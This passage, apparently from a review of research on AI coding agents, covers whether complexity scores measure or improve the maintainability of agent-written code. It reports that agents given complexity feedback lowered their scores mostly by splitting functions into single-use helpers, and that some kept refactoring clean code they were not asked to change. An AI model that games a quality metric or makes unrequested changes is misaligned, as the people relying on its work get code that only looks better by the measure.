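| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
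| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts lowered both scores for every model, and the anti-slop prompt lowered them more. It reduced GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. The cost per checkpoint rose by about 12% on average.

The prompts' effect on correctness is less certain. The strict rate fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the other. The largest drop under the anti-slop prompt was GPT 5.5's, from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 solved checkpoints to 18. Each row is a single run, and one early mistake can fail all the later checkpoints of a problem, so a few unlucky errors could produce much of that drop. GPT 5.4's isolated rate rose slightly under both prompts. I read the table as weak evidence that the prompts reduced correctness somewhat and strong evidence that they did not improve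 it.

With the prompts, the code started out cleaner but still got worse at about the same rate as without them, except that GPT 5.4's code improved slightly with the anti-slop prompt. Complexity also kept rising in the projects that gave agents written rules.

The anti-slop prompt also names several of the patterns that the scores count. A lower score may therefore mean that the agent wrote better code, or that it replaced those patterns with something equally unhelpful. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The worry is stronger when the agent receives the measurements themselves.

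### Feeding the measurements back

Agents are good at clearing static analysis warnings. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a tool's warnings about its code and asked it to improve the code. The frequency of style problems fell from 84–87% to 11–33%, and security problems also fell. Gains in correctness were limited.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports the most informative test, partly because it used 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After each turn in which an agent changed code, the software listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to bring it under the limit. In a control, the agent got the same instructions just as often, but without any measurements. In other runs, the software also listed the lines that the agent's own tests did not reach.

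| Model | Erosion with the reminder only | Change with complexity reports | Change in hidden tests passed, with both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | −0.43 | −2.4 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −5.8 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −0.69 | −2.8 points |

Erosion nearly disappeared. This was bound to happen if the agents kept each function's complexity at 6 or less as instructed, because erosion counts only functions with a complexity above 10. For Haiku, most of the reduction came from the reminder alone, which cut erosion by 0.38 before the agent received any measurements.

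To check how the agents had reduced erosion, Chapados and colleagues recalculated it as if every helper function called from only one place were back inside its caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, so most of it depended on splits like the one that took function A from 0.80 to 0. But total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for these models, and their code became less verbose, so some of the simplification was real. On a different benchmark, where agents rebuild Python libraries, total branching changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM, although their erosion still fell.

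The code did not work any better. None of the changes in the last column of the table is statistically significant. Averaged over the four models, the share of hidden tests the agents passed fell by 1.7 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Some runs produced no result, and under two pessimistic assumptions about them the loss becomes 2.3 or 4.0 points and is significant. On the library benchmark, the average rose by 3.1 points, which is similarly uncertain. Chapados and colleagues suggest that simpler code might help more in much larger programs, which is possible but untested.

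### When the agent refactors existing code

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent running a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refactor 24,620 solutions to programming puzzles. The agent refactored each solution twice, once using only its own judgement and once with access to the Code Health score and list of code smells from CodeScene, Borg's employer.

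| Language | Score improved, without and with the tool | Still passed the tests, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 31%, 70% | 62.1%, 59.8% |
| Java | 47%, 82% | 77.2%, 68.6% |
| Python | 43%, 77% | 82.4%, 78.7% |

Without the tool, the agent mostly renamed things. With it, the agent broke long functions into shorter ones, and large and deeply nested functions became much rarer. But functions with too many arguments, another code smell, became more common. Code that moves into its own function loses access to the variables around it, so the caller has to pass them in. In the Java programs, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. The agent also did some of this without the tool, but less.

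The agent never saw the tests and rarely ran its own code, which explains why even the unguided refactorings broke between 18% and 38% of the programs. An agent that could run the tests would presumably have caught many of these errors. In C++, 575 of the guided runs failed because the connection to the tool crashed, which is more than enough to explain the 2.3-point drop in the pass rate. The 8.6-point drop in Java has no such explanation. The guided runs also used three to five times as many tokens.

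On the worst code, with a Code Health score below about 5 to 7 depending on the language, runs guided by the tool were less likely than unguided ones to produce a refactoring that raised the score and still passed the tests. These thresholds are rough because few programs scored that low, especially in Python. But a team that uses an agent to refactor its most tangled files should probably expect more breakage there. Hagatulah and colleagues say they measured whether an agent can raise the Code Health score, which the tool itself supplied as the target.

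Unrequested refactoring carries some risk. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that when agents mixed refactoring into their bug fixes, their patches compiled less often and did not resolve significantly more issues. Agents mixed in refactoring less often than human developers did.

One defence is to accept a change only if it passes several checks. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that repairs SonarQube warnings and keeps a repair only if the project builds, the original warning is gone, no new warnings have appeared and the tests still pass. These checks would catch many of the failures in the puzzle experiment, but not a pointless split into four helpers, which triggers no new warning unless a rule covers it.

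### Knowing when to stop

An agent has no natural place to stop when its score can always improve a little. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor each of 60 small, already clean Java programs ten times in a row, without giving a reason or a target. The requests were deliberately awkward, but some real users do behave this way.

SonarQube's figures for cognitive complexity, code smells and the technical debt ratio all dropped sharply after the first request and then levelled off, and every model's code reached the top maintainability rating. Even so, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the shorter programs, GPT-5.4 changed about 31 times as many lines as the original contained and never stopped within the ten turns. The later rounds added more code and made classes depend more on one another, but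 the measures that levelled off don't count either change. A team that watched only its SonarQube dashboard would have seen an excellent result after the first round and missed the problems that developed over the next nine.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often the agents split code into new functions and classes and how often they merged it back. GPT-5.5 averaged 22.6 splits and 0.1 merges on each of the larger programs. Agents therefore favour splitting even without a complexity warning, and a warning makes them split more.

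### Moving complexity or removing it

A program that has to follow sixty business rules needs a certain number of decisions, whichever functions contain them. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) tested how much prompts and feedback change the number of decisions and how much they only move decisions between functions. Claude Opus 4.8 made sixty successive changes to one part of a web application that had two versions. One version used the Java framework Spring, where each new rule normally goes into an existing function. The other used Sagenschneider's own framework, OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a separate function. Some runs had only the change requests, some had an automatic quality check, and some had the scoring formula in the prompt. Sagenschneider ran each combination ten times.

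Total cyclomatic complexity in the finished application varied by only 15% across all the combinations. The complexity that the changes added varied by up to 29% within one version, so it was only loosely "conserved". At least in the Spring version, giving the agent the formula hardly reduced the added complexity, from 248 points to 238, but it did spread the complexity out about as much as in the OfficeFloor code.

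Sagenschneider measured comprehension, cost and time, and the code with its complexity concentrated in fewer places did better than the spread-out code on all three. He wrote the framework behind the spread-out version, so the result goes against his interest, which makes it more believable. It comes from one part of one application and one model, but a low erosion score would lead a team to expect the opposite.

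## Do the metrics predict which code is harder to change?

Complexity scores are useful to a software team only if code with worse scores is harder to change. The most direct test is to give the same worker the same later task twice, once on top of an agent's code and once on top of the developers' code, and check whether the scores predict which version causes more trouble. Two research groups ran this test in 2026 with agents as the workers. In both experiments, the agents' success rate was about five percentage points lower when they built on agent code, but the complexity of that code was a weak predictor of which tasks they failed.

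### Rewriting a function, then fixing it

Patel and colleagues, from New York University and Carnegie Mellon University, built their experiment, CodeThread, out of existing benchmarks. It adds a step before each benchmark task. In the toy login project, it would work like this:

1. Delete the body of `find_user` and keep only its name and arguments.
2. Give an agent a description of the function and have it write the body again.
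3. Run the tests. The new function must pass the pass-to-pass tests and still fail the fail-to-pass tests, so it has to do what the original did, including the useless database query.
4. Give the same model the original issue twice, once with the rewritten function in place and once with the developers' function.
5. Grade both fixes with the benchmark's usual tests.

The two runs use the same task, model and tests, so any difference in their results comes from either the inherited code or chance.

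Patel and colleagues used 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench, covering 78 projects and ten languages. They write that the filter in step 3 keeps a large majority of the tasks, but their results list only 754 of the 1,377 for MiniMax M2.5 and 704 for GLM 4.7. An agent fails the filter if its function breaks something or happens to fix the issue too early. The experiment therefore covers only cases in which an agent reproduced both the function and its fault.

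Adding up the published counts across the four benchmarks gives these totals:

| Model | Tasks | Solved on the developers' code | Solved on the agent's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 583 | 322 | 295 | −4.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 519 | 249 | 244 | −1.0 points |
| GLM 4.7 | 704 | 374 | 312 | −8.8 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 754 | 417 | 380 | −4.9 points |

The agents solved 131 fewer tasks on agent-written code than on the developers' code, a drop of 5.1 percentage points, and GLM accounts for almost half of that drop. Patel and colleagues emphasise a breakdown by benchmark, limited to the tasks that all four models attempted. In 12 of its 16 comparisons, the agents solved more tasks on the developers' code. The changes on agent-written code range from a gain of 6.2 points for Claude on FeatBench to a loss of 13.1 points for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude's gain is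 less reliable because it amounts to one of only 16 shared FeatBench tasks, while GLM's loss is about 34 of 259 tasks.

Each model attempted each task only once per version, and CodeThread has no repeat runs on identical code to show how much the results vary by chance. In 454 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. It succeeded on the developers' version in 64.3% of these pairs, or about 292 against 162, which is too lopsided to be chance. But if all 162 splits in favour of agent code were luck, luck would have produced about as many in the other direction, and only about 130 of the 454 would be due to differences in the code.

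### What predicted the split outcomes

To find out what distinguished the 292 cases from the 162, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 split outcomes with complete data. The regression estimates how each feature changes the odds that the developers' version succeeded. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. A ratio of 1.83 turns even odds (a 50% chance) into odds of 1.83 to 1 (about 65%).

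| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in the agent's rewritten code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Extra cognitive complexity in the agent's rewritten code | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Extra Halstead volume in the agent's rewritten code | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Extra logical lines in the agent's rewritten code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Rewritten code changes input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
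| Extra logical lines in the later fix | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| How often the other three models solved the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

None of the four scores for the rewritten code predicted which version would succeed. The size of the later fix did, but it is known only after the work is finished, and a struggling agent may write more code. The last row controls for task difficulty. Its direction makes sense, because agents fail very hard tasks on both versions, so those tasks never show one version succeeding and the other failing.

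The intervals are wide, so cognitive complexity could still have a moderate effect in either direction. The four scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. But Patel and colleagues plotted each score separately and found nearly the same distribution whichever version had won.

A more serious limit is that the two versions of a function probably differed little in structure. A language model wrote the descriptions that the agents worked from, and the published example, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, lists the arguments, the errors to raise and four implementation steps. Instructions this detailed leave an agent little to design. The null result therefore provides evidence about modest differences in complexity, but little evidence about functions like the 240-line `main()` that an agent produced in SlopCodeBench.

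*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports that agent code increased complexity and verbosity more than human code did. This is compatible with the regression, because agent code can score worse and cause more failures on average even if the tasks where it scores worse are not the ones where it fails. In that case, the scores would be of little help in deciding which patches to send back.

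All the features together explain little. The regression's McFadden R² is 0.069, where 0 means the features don't improve the predictions at all and values near 1 mean the predictions are almost perfect. If most of the split outcomes were due to luck, no set of features could have done much better.

### A simpler function that failed the next task

Only one property of the rewritten code predicted trouble, and it covers three kinds of change. The agent may add or remove a check that stops the function on some inputs, silently substitute a default for a missing or invalid value, or raise or catch errors differently from the developers.

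In one Python case, the developers' function rejected a call with two lists as arguments, and the agent's rewrite accepted it. Simplified, and with invented names, the difference looks like this:

```python
# Developers' version
def combine(a, b):
    if isinstance(a, list) and isinstance(b, list):
        raise TypeError("pass at most one list")
    return build(a, b)

# Agent's version
def combine(a, b):
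    return build(a, b)
```

The agent's version passed the existing tests, so none of them depended on this check. The later task required a change to a different function, and the agent left this one unchanged. A test for the later task then made the call with two lists and failed because the call didn't raise an error.

In this sketch, the developers' version has a cognitive complexity of 2 and a cyclomatic complexity of 3. The agent's version scores 0 and 1, so it looks better on both metrics even though it caused the failure.

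In a C example, the problem was a silent error rather than a missing check. The developers' function moved part of a database from one server to another and returned zero if a step failed, so that the calling code could react. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on.

Patel and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, label these changes. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48 on whether the change concerned input checks or error handling, but had seen the model's answers first. Labels from a second model, Kimi K2.6, gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70.

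Some of the changes may come from the descriptions rather than the agents' habits. The Astropy description requires an error when the two inputs have incompatible shapes, but its four implementation steps don't include a check for this. If the developers' function also lacks this check, an agent that follows the description is counted as having changed the input checks.

The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V4 Pro to trace the failures in 262 cases where only the developers' version succeeded and the agent's rewrite differed in more than style. In 86% of these cases, the later fix did not change that difference. The model traced the failing test to the difference in only 54 cases (20.6%). For about three-quarters of the failures, the cause is unknown.

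### Three tasks in a row

In CodeThread, the inherited code always passes the existing tests. In practice, an agent may also inherit its own mistakes. SWE-Maintain, by Pan and colleagues from Peking University and three other universities, includes this case. Each of its 100 episodes has three tasks, which are successive changes from the history of a Python project. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own earlier work, whether or not that work was correct. It starts each task in a new session and never sees the tests.

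Before using an episode, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' patches in order and checked that the earlier tests still passed after each one, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in an agent's run, the agent's changes must have caused the failure.

They ran five agent programs, including OpenHands and Claude Code, with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks:

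| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from the developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code | Difference | Difference counting only the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's starting code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Agent's starting code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
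| As above, without tasks the earlier changes had already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Every combination of program and model solved fewer new tasks when it started from its own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because on the first task of each episode, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in favour of the runs that went on to use the agent's own code.

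Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways agent code could hinder later work. The code may be correct but awkward to build on, which they call code debt, or it may already fail tests from earlier tasks, which they call inherited test failures. Two-thirds of the later tasks began with inherited failures, and nearly all of the loss occurred in those tasks. In the remaining third, agents started from code that passed the earlier tests and did about as well as when they started from the developers' code.

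One of the projects reads patch files. The first task was to add a helper that accepts a patch as a string:

```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent
```

The developers' helper used `StringIO`, which makes a string behave like an open file. The agent's helper used `splitlines()`, which drops the line endings, and it failed its tests. In the next task, the agent had to make another function accept strings. It used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it copied `splitlines()` and failed again when it started from its own. Each helper is a single statement with no branches, so both have a cognitive complexity of 0 and a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

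In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, however, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task, so the next task started without the feature. Agents almost never repaired inherited failures, which is unsurprising because nobody asked them to and they could not run the tests. If a project kept the tests for each change and ran them all after every patch, the agent would see many of these faults immediately, so the gap would probably be smaller than 14 points for a careful team.

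### One association with cognitive complexity

Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of an agent's earlier change that might explain why it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. For each of the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, they compared the agent's change with the developers' change for the same task.

Only one result from the two experiments linked higher cognitive complexity to code that was harder to change. Agents failed 283 of the 619 tasks when they started from the developers' code, but solved 53 of those when they started from their own. Among those 283 tasks, success was more likely if the agent's earlier change was simpler than the developers'. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity multiplied the odds of success by about 0.39, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.88.

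This is weak evidence that the metrics predict which code is harder to change. Complexity had no detectable association with the 36 cases in which the agent failed when starting from its own code but succeeded when starting from the developers' code. It also didn't predict how many tokens (the units in which models process text) the agent used, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to the reading time that the score tracks in people. Pan and colleagues estimated 24 associations, and about one of them would look significant by chance. They call the analysis exploratory and rely only on a property that mattered repeatedly, which is whether the earlier change had already touched the functions that the next task needed. Having touched them more than doubled the odds of this kind of success and reduced token use by 14%.

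### Why the two experiments disagree about working code

In CodeThread, agents lost about five points even though all the rewritten functions had passed the existing tests. But in SWE-Maintain, code that passed the earlier tests caused no measurable loss.

The tests probably explain part of this, because passing the earlier tests is stronger evidence of correct code in SWE-Maintain than in CodeThread. In SWE-Maintain, the tests for each task include some that fail before the developers' change and pass after it, so they exercise what the agent had to write. CodeThread relies on the tests the project already had, which can miss parts of a deleted function, such as the rejection of two lists.

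The later tasks there also depend less on the agent's code. Of the 200 later tasks, 55 are unrelated to the earlier ones, and 78 change no file that an earlier developer patch changed. In CodeThread, the later task is designed to depend on the rewritten functions.

Size may matter too. The median SWE-Maintain project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks in CodeThread change about 11 functions in five files on average. CodeThread's losses averaged 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring, which is consistent with inherited code mattering more in larger tasks. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and their results ranged from a gain of 2.9 points for GPT-5 to a loss of 15.7 for GLM.

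The choice of models can explain some of the difference, since GPT-5 lost only one point in CodeThread while GLM lost nearly nine. SWE-Maintain used newer models, but neither experiment included the strongest current ones.

The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. Pan and colleagues write that their result rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. That is true when earlier tests must also pass, but when only the new task counts, the interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6. The 619 pairs also come from the easier tasks, where the agent had managed so far. The comparison is fair because both runs attempt the same tasks, but the result may not hold for harder ones.

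### Tests that fit the developers' code

The later tests may favour the developers' code in both experiments. The developers' next patch passed those tests when applied to their own earlier code, so that code must already have everything the tests rely on. The agent's version may differ in ways nobody had specified.

Pan and colleagues reduced this problem but did not remove it. They had two outside reviewers check that the instructions required everything the tests check, and they wrote the tests for 108 of the 300 tasks from the instructions alone. Even so, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or attributes, or functions that took different arguments. When they counted only starting code that ran but gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was still 4.4 points, so mismatched names do not fully explain it. In CodeThread, the agent keeps the original function names and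 arguments, which rules out most such mismatches.

A case from SWE-Maintain shows how hard it is to decide what is fair. The first task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

The agent instead replaced `xrange` only in the method that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. By the third task, later commits had added code that used `xrange` elsewhere in the file. With that code added to the agent's version, eight of ten tests failed because `xrange` was undefined.

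Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent fixed a symptom and missed the wider requirement. Their criticism is reasonable, since a file-wide definition is safer. But in a real project, whoever wrote the later code would have run it on top of the agent's version, seen the error and written `range`. The experiment adds the developers' later code to the agent's earlier change, so some of the failures would never have happened in a project that the agent had actually worked on.

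The two experiments most plausibly show that agent code is a good starting point for other agents to the extent that tests cover the behaviour the next task relies on. Neither experiment gives much reason to think a complexity score could replace those tests.

### People as maintainers

Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because including them would have meant recruiting developers for every task. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with people. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the Code Health score, and three of the other researchers are consultants at Equal Experts, a company that sells AI-assisted software development. Most of the rest are at Lund University.

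The experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 solutions with AI assistance and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

| Second phase | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending unassisted code (35 people) |
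|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average Code Health (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment rules out only a very large slowdown. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a one in six chance of detecting a small effect.

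Much of the recorded time also had little to do with the inherited code. Participants had to set up the project, and many were new to Java or out of practice. Nearly half of participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers used people's own estimates of how long they had worked. One participant recorded an hour and a half but thought the code changes themselves had taken less than five minutes.

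The researchers randomly assigned who extended which solution, but not who used AI in the first phase. They had people who already preferred working with AI use it, and this group had less Java experience. The experiment therefore compares code by people who like AI tools with code by people who mostly don't, although a second analysis adjusted for Java skill.

People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of the solutions, against 31% for the other group, and introduced a long compound condition in 18%, against 3%. Complexity scores penalise both patterns, yet the group that produced them more often was, if anything, faster. But the researchers compared groups by how the first solution was written and did not check whether its Code Health predicted the time needed to extend it. The scores varied so little, with first-phase averages of 8.3 and 8.4, that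 a check would probably have found no relationship.

The data are from late 2024, when participants mainly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent. The result is mildly reassuring about this kind of AI-assisted programming, but it hardly applies to a repository that agents have been writing for months.

### Code Health and what AI models break

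The inherited versions in the studies so far have been fairly alike, which makes it hard to tell whether any score is useful. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), again from a team at CodeScene and Lund University, used code that differed more. The team took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-competition problems, half with a healthy Code Health score (9 or above) and half with a lower one. They had AI models refactor each file to make it more maintainable, then ran the tests to see whether it still worked.

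| Model | Files | Broken, healthy files | Broken, other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 5,000 | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5,000 | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4-32B | 5,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,000 | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 5,000 | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 4% | 5% |

The five smaller models broke healthy files significantly less often than unhealthy ones. The two Claude setups showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. They refactored only a fifth as many files, and Sonnet's interval runs from 7.1 points fewer breakages on healthy files to 1.6 points more, so the test could easily have missed a useful effect. Claude Code broke few files partly because it attempted only modest changes. In about two-thirds of the files that still worked, Code Health did not change, and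 most of the edits were renaming and formatting.

A difference between averages may not be enough to make useful predictions. Borg and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which files each of the five smaller AI models would break, using Code Health, the number of lines, and a measure of how predictable the text was to the AI model. Its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Code Health reached 0.95 when matching professionals' opinions of Java files. The two results come from different code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that matching experts' judgments of which code is bad is much easier than predicting what will go wrong when somebody changes it.

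Code Health was the most informative of the three inputs, well ahead of the number of lines. But Borg and colleagues had selected only files of 60 to 120 lines, and line count can't predict much when it varies so little. Code Health and line count had tied on the files that professionals had rated, which varied more in length.

Low Code Health may also not have caused the breakages. Harder competition problems tend to need more complicated code, which is easier to break however well it is written. A model also has more to restructure in unhealthy files, and each extra edit is another chance to make a mistake. Among the files that Sonnet refactored successfully, it raised the score of 82% of the unhealthy ones and 58% of the healthy ones. To separate these explanations, a study would need to request the same edit in healthy and unhealthy solutions to the same problem.

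Borg and colleagues recommend that companies start by using AI tools on healthy code, or improve the code before using them, and expect more human involvement where the score is low. Their results support this for small models that refactor a file in one attempt without running it. The results don't show whether requiring a minimum score of 9 would prevent any failures by a strong agent that can run the tests and correct its own errors.
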